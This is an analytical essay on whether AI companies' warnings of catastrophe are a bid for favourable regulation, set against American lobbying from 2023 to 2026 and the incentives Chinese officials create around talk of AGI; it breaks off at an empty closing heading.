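People who say that the warnings are a bid for favourable rules can mean at least three different things, and each predicts different lobbying.

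The most familiar version of the argument is that warnings lead to rules that burden a lab's rivals. Suppose a safety law costs every lab $50 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that pace, complying would cost it less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, compared with 10% for a rival with annual revenue of $500 million. A large lab might welcome such a law if it kept out enough small competitors.

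AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, makes a second version of the claim, that talk of distant dangers distracts politicians from present harms. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies, which fought regulation from the 1950s by saying that more research was needed. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do something new by directing attention to disasters that haven't happened. While politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes in 2023, executives began to talk about the end of civilisation. He doubts that the executives planned this together, and thinks they saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

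The third version is about the race with China. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI has persuaded governments to support AI companies with investment and executive power, and not to regulate them. It thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they make AI look all-powerful and suggest that America must keep it away from China. It cites a precedent from the 1980s, when worries about Japan helped the Reagan administration justify a billion-dollar AI programme that failed.

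| Version of the claim | What labs that issue warnings should lobby for |
|---|---|
| Warnings burden rivals | Costly rules, with few exemptions for small companies |
| Distant dangers distract | Rules about future catastrophes in place of rules about present harms |
| The race wins public support | Public money, electricity, limits on chip exports and few rules at home |

### What the labs lobbied for

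California gave the labs two chances to support rules on catastrophic risk. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for licences. It said that Washington should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken it, including removing penalties that applied before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom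 vetoed it.

The fight over SB 1047 does little to support the claim about rivals. The bill was the most serious attempt in America to turn warnings of catastrophe into law. Of the two labs best known for those warnings, OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic asked for a milder version. Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that laws written so early risked imposing pointless compliance work while missing the real dangers. That sounds reasonable, but a company that didn't want the rules would give the same explanation.

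Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI didn't, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or under European rules.

Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so the law changed little for Anthropic but forced other large labs to adopt the same practices. This is the best argument that Anthropic wanted rules that burden its rivals. But the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so those rivals were companies like Meta and Musk's xAI. If Anthropic had wanted to keep out small competitors, it should have asked for a lower threshold.

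The labs also disagreed about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws. Republicans in Congress tried that year to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, without passing federal rules to replace the state ones. Amodei opposed this ban in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December, but states kept passing them.

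In August 2025, investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who prefer light national rules. Its main backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

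Anthropic's donation was less than a thousandth of what it raised from investors that month, so the money itself doesn't prove much. The company probably risked more by funding opposition to the president's policy on state laws. Brockman's donation is harder to reconcile with what he has said since. He helped pay for a campaign against strict AI rules and then, in November 2026, signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The two are compatible if he wants companies to set the limits. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that OpenAI's essay mentions no role for government and no means of enforcement.

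The money didn't produce a friendly Congress. Democrats won both houses that month, and several new governors had campaigned on tougher rules for data centres.

The distraction claim doesn't explain events in California any better, because labs that wanted catastrophe laws as a distraction should have welcomed SB 1047. It fits OpenAI's March 2025 submission a little better, since OpenAI wanted to avoid copyright rules, and copyright is a present concern. But OpenAI argued for this by talking about China and didn't mention extinction. Anthropic's proposals don't fit the claim at all. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary that shares the title of Amodei's essay, says states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

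Kayser-Bril's own evidence is mostly about timing. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it. But Altman and Amodei didn't sign that letter, and Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Kayser-Bril also points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, started talking about extinction in September 2023 and later tried to water down the EU's AI Act. But the law that European lawmakers agreed on in December 2023 kept rules against discrimination, and concern about the more distant danger led them to add duties for companies that make the most powerful general models.

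Researchers have tested experimentally how warnings of AI catastrophe affect the public, though not how they affect politicians. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in America and Britain. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

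Politicians' time is more limited than the public's capacity for worry, so talk of extinction could still distract them from more immediate harms. The 2023 Senate hearing is a possible example. Senator Richard Blumenthal's opening remarks were about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), but people mostly remember the hearing for Altman's call for licensing. However, Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a privacy law afterwards, and it had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before anyone there worried about extinction.

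The race claim fits the record best. OpenAI, in its submission, and Altman, in his second testimony, asked for almost everything in the last row of the table. The claim also fits Amodei in one respect, because he wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz lists three bills on the subject that he supports. Such limits burden Anthropic's Chinese rivals, which are very short of chips, and Amodei justifies them partly by how dangerous AI could be in the wrong hands.

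So the strongest example of a lab using warnings of danger to obtain rules against competitors involves foreign competitors. Even this is an inefficient way for Anthropic to gain an advantage over DeepSeek, because Anthropic has to argue with Nvidia, whose chips it uses, while OpenAI and Google benefit just as much without doing so.

Still, most of what labs gained from the race story didn't depend on risk talk. Altman got a warm reception in 2025 by promising AGI and warning about China, and would probably have got a cooler one if he had repeated his 2023 warnings.

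### What seventeen policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is the best study of how AI companies influence American policy, but it is older than most of these events. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. Most were in America, a few were in Europe, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

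Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The experts explained what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then picked the most relevant items from a list of ways an industry can influence policy. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture to include both a company getting a useful law weakened and a company getting a harmful law passed. Most people in AI who use the term mean only the second.

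Most of the experts feared that companies would bring about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of the three thought that AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers yet because they had hardly begun to make money. Another said that such barriers don't matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The law in the example above would add $50 million, or only 5%, to that cost.

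The experts interviewed thought companies' influence was strongest over what policymakers discuss. They raised this in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct lobbying in 13, funding of academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. One example of companies shaping the discussion was telling officials that America had to avoid regulation to win an arms race with China.

The experts gave several reasons, sincere and cynical, why a company might support regulation. It might care about public safety, or want to embarrass a competitor that is behaving badly. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they don't have to spend more and their competitors have to catch up. This fairly describes how SB 53 affected Anthropic.

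Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. But Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Time magazine found, for example, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. Altman gave no hint of this when he called for regulation in 2023.

Seventeen experts can't establish how common any of this is, and people outside the companies may not know the companies' motives. One reason for doubting that labs want barriers no longer holds, since Anthropic and OpenAI now make a great deal of money. But later events support the main worry. One expert feared that companies would limit regulation to self-regulation, and in September 2026 they signed a White House agreement to police themselves.

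### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a speech saying he was deeply afraid of what AI might become. He compared people to children who turn on the light hoping the shapes in their bedroom are only clothes on a chair, but find real creatures.

David Sacks, a venture investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

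Amodei replied a week later. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said Anthropic had preferred a federal standard, but Congress was too slow. Most of the reply was about how much he agreed with the administration. He praised its AI plan, quoted Vice-President JD Vance approvingly and mentioned a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

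Sacks was right that Anthropic had campaigned for state laws. Amodei says the company helped to pass SB 53, New York's law and, in 2026, one in Illinois. Sacks's claim that such laws hurt start-ups is weaker, because a start-up that builds an app on top of Claude doesn't train frontier models and has no duties under them. But Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, reports that start-ups dispute whether the revenue thresholds spare them extra compliance work. A large customer might, for example, expect a small supplier to follow the same rules as a big one.

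Sacks had interests too, as an investor in technology companies that would prefer less regulation, though that doesn't make him wrong. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2024 that some accusations of regulatory capture come from people who benefit from making them.

In this exchange, an official publicly punished risk talk, and Anthropic changed its tone more than its position. Amodei emphasised patriotism and common ground in his reply, which looks like tailoring. But he didn't withdraw his support for SB 53, and he published *The Adolescence of Technology* three months later. If Anthropic's risk talk was meant to win favour with the Trump administration, the company continued it despite clear evidence that it wasn't working.

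### What the government punished Anthropic for

The government did far more harm to Anthropic in February 2026. Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Officials normally apply that label to suppliers an enemy might use to sabotage military systems.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Nolan reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

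The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A lab that never mentioned extinction could have refused for the same reasons and ended up in the same court, so the dispute doesn't show that Washington penalises risk talk.

The comparison with OpenAI supports this. Altman has warned about catastrophe for years and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, he announced that OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Both companies had warned about AI, but only OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon that night.

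The penalties may not be completely separate, though. Officials who already saw Anthropic as fear-mongering probably had less patience with its conditions. The district court judge also thought that officials had punished Anthropic for what it said as well as for what it refused to sell. But that speech was mainly about the Pentagon's use of AI and had little to do with superintelligence.

| What happened to Anthropic | Is it a penalty for risk talk? |
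|---|---|
| Sacks's accusation, October 2025 | Yes, combined with its support for state laws |
| Ban and supply-chain designation, February 2026 | Mostly for refusing military uses |
| Consumer protection investigation, 2026 | Unclear, and OpenAI faces one too |
| Possible nationalisation | It hasn't happened, but risk talk makes it easier to justify |

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which is conducting the investigation, had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Since the agency is investigating both companies, the subpoenas can't be a simple punishment for Anthropic's politics. But executives who say their products are dangerous give investigators an obvious subject to ask about.

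Anthropic also describes political risks in its prospectus. It says the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers could delay buying Claude, refuse to buy it or demand more protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation and Amodei's own reputation among the risks that stood out.

Nationalisation is the political risk most closely connected to what executives say about AGI. If a company tells officials that its next product could threaten humanity, some will ask why a private company owns it. Sales forecasts and talk of curing cancer don't usually prompt that question.

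Anthropic probably could not have expected these consequences in 2023, when senators of both parties were eager to agree with the people who warned them about AI. The early warnings did the company little harm and may even have been popular. The later ones hurt it, so they are better evidence that Amodei means what he says. He may still hope to gain from regulation, because a company can accept harm today in return for rules that it expects a different government to pass.

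### Optimism and self-policing

By 2026 the Trump administration had begun to accept that AI needed some oversight. In June Trump signed an order that gives the government access to the most advanced models before their release. He had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before, but aides persuaded him that he couldn't put it off indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The order gives officials 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier proposal.

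Amodei called the order an incremental step in the right direction. He thought minds had changed because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system. If he is right, those findings influenced Washington much more than years of warnings about what AI might do.

On September 29, 2026, Trump gathered the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it morally binding, so a company that breaks it faces no legal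 penalty.

Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Both had signed up to it, or at least praised it, and each described it in a way that suited his own argument.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. He said the technology would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. An executive who talks about superintelligence in Washington is now using the government's vocabulary, and is more likely to get into trouble for saying that someone should slow the technology down.

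The accord fits poorly with the idea that companies win rules against their rivals by warning about risk. The company that had warned most got the same one-page promise as everyone else, and Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, signed it too. The accord is closer to AI Now's account, in which the government wants to win the race and companies are happy to be trusted.

### The rules Amodei proposed in autumn 2026

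Two weeks before the accord, Amodei published a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier lab, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and America would then try to coordinate with China. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

Karpf (2026), in the Tech Policy Press article *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator invited in by a lab has no such power. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, which gave the company an obvious reason to propose that everyone slow down.

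Amodei's second essay, published on November 30 along with news of Anthropic's training delay, answers some of this. Amodei set out five principles for legislation, and the government would have real power under them:

- Labs would assess the risks of models that they use internally, as well as those they sell.
- A government agency, or testers it licenses, would examine the most capable models. The government could stop a lab from releasing a model or even from training it.
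- Outside evaluators would have the same access as employees.
- A lab would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
- An agency would hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without good enough safety and security.

Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. Altman suggested similar licensing for powerful models in 2023 but was no longer asking for it in 2025.

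The rules would apply to very few companies. Anthropic's framework from June covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that penalties would depend on a company's global revenue, so the largest labs would pay the most. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If the autumn rules had similar thresholds, they would exempt small start-ups and mainly affect Anthropic and its largest competitors.

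Whether Anthropic would gain on those competitors depends on the details. Suppose it is three months ahead of a rival, and both have to stop at the same level of capability until they can show their models are safe.

| Time each lab needs to show that its model is safe | Anthropic's lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Both need six months | Three months |
| Anthropic needs three months, the rival six | Six months |
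| Anthropic needs six months, then publishes its method and the rival uses it at once | None |

A slowdown therefore helps whichever lab is best at safety, which may not be the leader. Anthropic presumably thinks it is the best at safety. Amodei says he wants to reward companies for safety work, so he would say the rule was working as intended, while a critic could say it was designed around Anthropic's strengths, and both could be right. Amodei has also said he wants labs to publish their safety methods so that competitors can adopt them. If Anthropic does so promptly, the last row is closest to what would happen.

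The waiting period is harder to interpret. Anthropic has adopted one, but only for 14 days. Amodei may want the law to require a longer wait because it would ruin a lab whose rivals didn't wait too, which is a standard reason for having laws. He might also be accepting a short wait to make a larger demand on everyone else look fair. Publishing the result of each wait would help outsiders judge whether waiting achieves anything.

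He previously suggested limiting the computing power that labs use for research, but now prefers limits based on capability. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would have directly reduced demand for chips, so Nvidia and its investors have less to fear from capability limits. So does Anthropic, which spends heavily on computing power.

Other parts of the proposal would leave Anthropic more exposed to state regulation and lawsuits. A company seeking favourable rules would normally want one national standard that overrides stricter state laws, and some protection from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei rejects both. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and that complying with it shouldn't shield AI companies from liability. Anthropic's fast-growing sales and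 new shareholders would make it an attractive company to sue.

The most surprising part of the proposal is that Trump's officials would run the agency that decides which models a lab may train, if a bill passed soon. Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His officials have already designated Anthropic a security risk, and a court has found that they retaliated against it. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, but Anthropic would still be giving its opponents in government a new way to stop its work.

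## What Beijing rewards and what it makes risky to say

Anthropic could sue the officials who punished it and fund a group that opposed their policies. A Chinese AI company that fell out with Beijing would have far fewer ways to fight back, and it needs the government's permission for more things. Officials decide whether it can release a chatbot or sell shares, and since 2026 they have also decided whether some of its best engineers can go abroad.

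Beijing probably has enough power to make every executive in China's AI industry say the same thing about AGI. It evidently hasn't tried very hard to do so, since Liang Wenfeng, Eddie Wu and Robin Li disagree about AGI in public.

### What officials can give and withhold

Meetings with national leaders are the most visible reward. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping in early 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's rise to fame. He had already said that his goal was AGI, which didn't keep him from being invited but doesn't seem to have helped him much either. According to ChinaTalk, the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD. The meeting with Li was reportedly about the government's annual work report, which later promoted AI Plus and AI-enabled phones. This kind of attention favours talk of practical use and national strength.

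Chinese government contracts favour self-reliance. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to take 20% off the price of domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of 120 yuan would count as 96 and beat a foreign bid of 100. Sun says Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips early because large public contracts had come to require it in practice. A lab that wants such contracts has much more reason to talk about Huawei's chips than about superintelligence.

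Computing subsidies mostly work the same way. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. But local governments also offer money specifically for AGI. Anhui province helped run a 2023 AGI contest that drew more than 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. ChinaTalk found that the detailed terms of such local programmes mostly covered uses such as health care, city management and self-driving cars. Applicants probably do best by putting AGI in the title and proposing a practical project of this kind. This fits Afra Wang's suspicion that founders use the term partly to get subsidies.

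A company also has to register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public, a process that can take several months. Alvin Graylin's contacts told him that regulators mainly care whether AI-generated content follows state rules and avoids politically sensitive topics (Graylin and colleagues). Those rules cover what the chatbot says, so an executive can promise AGI at a conference without breaking them. But the company will need the same regulator to approve its next product, and has little to gain from telling officials there that the product might escape human control.

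Listing approval may affect the wording of warnings more directly. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to file with the securities regulator before listing abroad, including in Hong Kong, and the rules forbid their bankers and lawyers to disparage China's laws, policies or business environment in the documents. Zhipu and MiniMax both completed this process while telling investors they were pursuing AGI, so the regulator tolerates ambitious promises about technology. But a prospectus that called the government's AI rules too weak to prevent a catastrophe could breach that ban. The warnings in a Chinese prospectus could therefore be milder than those in Anthropic's, whatever the founders believe.

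The newest restrictions are on travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some executives. The same month, China introduced exit bans for people who officials think endanger its industrial or technological security (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

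Officials reportedly want to stop technology and talent from leaking abroad, especially after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion and Beijing made it undo the deal. They aren't trying to control what people say about AGI, but the curbs apply to people whose work they consider strategically important, so a researcher who announces that she is about to build AGI may give them a reason to keep her in China. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. A lab that earns its money abroad might therefore prefer to call its newest model useful rather than world-changing.

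### AI Plus and half a sentence on AGI

The government's own plans are the clearest guide to the message it prefers. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, sets out AI Plus. It wants AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to have a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It also wants AI used in science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. Its suggestions include farm drones, virtual teachers and software that helps doctors with diagnoses. None of the dated targets is for AGI.

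Parts of it could still appeal to an AGI lab. The cabinet asks for "patient capital", better ways to share investors' risks, support for several technical approaches and more tolerance of failed experiments.

The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, runs until 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who took part in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The plan devotes half a sentence to AGI. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, the planners add "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in Euclera's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*. The plan includes six programmes for AI Plus, covering areas from crop breeding to disaster relief.

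The government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, infers from this that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal. She thinks Chinese companies "know the boundaries", meaning that they can discuss AGI but shouldn't treat it as the only AI goal worth pursuing.

Even the half-sentence may not be about AGI. The planners' term, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous because its first two characters can also describe a part that fits many machines. The planners may only want to explore AI that can do many different jobs, which ChatGPT could arguably do already. Costigan translates the term as general-purpose AI, but Paul Triolo, another member of the forum, says the plan calls for exploring artificial general intelligence.

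Sometimes the context makes the term's meaning clear. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. Its task is to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities, so the term in its name means something like AGI, but the planners offer no such definition.

This ambiguity also affects claims about when AGI entered Chinese policy. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017. The five-year plan can be the first only if the phrase meant something else in the earlier documents.

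### Is AGI a goal of the Chinese state?

Some analysts think Beijing mainly wants useful AI and isn't racing to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the race a powerful but misleading narrative. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* reads the five-year plan as putting broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier research.

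Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, disagree with part of this. They were responding to articles by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for concentrating on applications. The researchers agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but say that it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say it backs several routes to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the real world.

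If embodied AI is the way to AGI, as several leading Chinese scientists believe, putting AI into factories and cities is also AGI research. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt at this in Wuhan. State-funded institutes there are supplying AI to local industry and building a "social simulator", a virtual society in which large numbers of AI agents interact. The developers want it to help officials manage cities, and hope the AI will become more general as it learns.

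This argument is right that AI Plus doesn't prove Beijing is indifferent to AGI. But it is hard to test, because it lets almost any use of AI count as a step towards AGI. The Jamestown Foundation takes it furthest. It reads the AI Plus targets as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although people could help meet them by buying phones with better assistants. It also sees AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi, though it acknowledges that he didn't use the term.

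Costigan overlooked one piece of evidence for CSET's side when she said that the half-sentence was as close as the plan got to AGI. In a list of brain-science projects, the planners also commit to building, rather than exploring, "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is one of the routes CSET describes.

Spending is harder to reinterpret than words. ChinaTalk reported in early 2025 that:

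- an earlier national AI "megaproject" had cost only about $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects.
- the industry ministry had made AGI a focus of one funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that aimed to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips.
- the state-owned Bank of China had promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but this also covered fields such as robotics, drones and new materials.

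By comparison, Brookings puts the AI spending that four American technology companies have announced for 2026 at $650 billion.

Wuhan's computing power is also modest. Its main AI computing centre had reached 400 petaflops, or 400,000 trillion operations a second, by September 2024. If this refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, the centre is equivalent to roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The whole city expected to have 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 such chips, for more than 1,000 AI companies and many other users. DeepSeek alone had the equivalent of about 20,000 similar chips. A government trying to reach AGI first through computing power wouldn't spread it so thinly, though brain-inspired methods might need less.

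The evidence is consistent with Beijing wanting AGI and paying some people to pursue it, without organising its spending or deadlines around getting there first. If so, CSET is right that AGI is a state goal, but the sceptics are right that Beijing isn't racing to reach it. Much of the spending evidence dates from early 2025, and the picture may have changed. The five-year plan calls for studies of ultra-large computing clusters, and state-owned companies have since bought shares in DeepSeek.

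An executive who says he wants AGI is therefore unlikely to offend Beijing, but a useful product would probably impress officials more than the promise of AGI.

### What happened to Jack Ma

People who think Chinese executives are afraid to speak often mention Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. On October 24, 2020, he told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that excessive regulation was stifling innovation. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history.

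Regulators summoned Ma on November 2. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months, and in April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). His speech may not have been the only reason, since regulators already had concerns about Ant's lending and published stricter draft rules for online lenders on the day they summoned him.

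Other founders almost certainly saw the lesson in Ma's case, but he got into trouble for criticising regulators, not for making frightening or extravagant claims about technology. If his case made executives avoid big claims about AI, the effect should be strongest at Alibaba. Yet Alibaba's Eddie Wu gave the 2025 speech about the road to superintelligence.

The case could still discourage executives from criticising the government's handling of AI. People in Chinese labs told Graylin that they found existing rules burdensome, but their chief executives don't attack those rules in public the way Altman and Amodei have attacked American proposals. Many warnings of catastrophe contain a similar criticism, because an executive who says that labs are moving too fast and nobody is stopping them implies that the government has failed to do so.

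No AI executive is known to have cited Ma as a reason for keeping quiet, and Ma is no longer out of favor. He attended Xi's meeting with business leaders in February 2025, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that the crackdown on technology companies was over. His return might reassure an executive, or the wait of more than four years might still make one cautious.

Officials also have subtler ways to control what companies say. H, the anonymous engineer in *Topology of "China AI"*, says DeepSeek needs approval for its external communications from the Communist Party's propaganda department in Hangzhou, its home city. H works for another company, so this is second-hand, and he thinks the requirement has more to do with regions competing for famous companies than with control from Beijing. In the same article, Wang notes that the producers of a popular Chinese podcast cut a passage in which the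 founder of the carmaker XPeng discussed building a factory in Mexico. The reason is unknown, but she suspects that moving production abroad is taboo. If she is right, Chinese executives have to be careful about some subjects that would sound harmless in America, though superintelligence isn't necessarily one of them.

### Warnings that officials allow

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed public, voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up teams to manage risks, be more open about what their models can do and support research on the safety of advanced AI. Zhipu had already signed similar international commitments in Seoul that May.

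The companies risked little by signing, since nobody can fine them for breaking a voluntary promise. But the commitments show that Chinese executives are willing to sign statements for their companies about the risks of advanced AI when an official or semi-official body asks them to. In these commitments, the companies promised to behave responsibly but did not tell the public that their products might kill everyone.

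Chen Deli, the DeepSeek researcher who warned about jobs in 2025, went further. He spoke at the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event in Wuzhen, in one of DeepSeek's first public appearances since it became famous. He said he was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society, and that technology companies should act as defenders of humanity when AI takes over most work. There was no visible punishment, and state-owned companies invested heavily in DeepSeek the following year. If H is right about the propaganda department, officials either approved Chen's remarks beforehand or didn't mind them enough to punish him publicly.

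Chinese officials have themselves warned about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites examples going back to a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council by China's ambassador. MIRI, an American institute that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has an interest in showing that China would cooperate to prevent it, but the documents it cites are real.

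China's AI safety framework is in its third version. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the previous version, released in 2025, is not binding, but the country's internet regulator guided the project. A researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the website of the regulator, which also licenses Chinese chatbots, that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, the "long-term survival of humanity" (China Daily, 2025). That is very close to what American executives say about extinction.

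Until recently, most of the discussion of AI's dangers came from experts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from the 2025 World Internet Conference discussed the dangers of advanced AI much more than earlier reports had, but official summaries of the main sessions didn't mention AI safety. The previous issue, *AI Safety in China #23*, described how an expert at a leading national security think tank had warned about losing control of AI.

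In July 2026, Xi himself told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and a leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that they "could have been written by me".

Xi's warning also had a diplomatic purpose. He urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, which is China's usual complaint about American chip restrictions. Chinese officials are comfortable using frightening language about the dangers of other countries' AI. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman criticised the American military's use of AI and said the dystopia in *The Terminator* might come true one day (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*).

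Senior academics and advisers seem to have the most freedom to warn about China's own AI. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of China's AI safety association names three of the association's leading figures: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest award; and Xue Lan, who advises the cabinet. Two other Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Signing evidently didn't end Zeng's career, since he now runs an institute in Beijing that studies catastrophic and existential risks.

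### Why executives don't mention extinction

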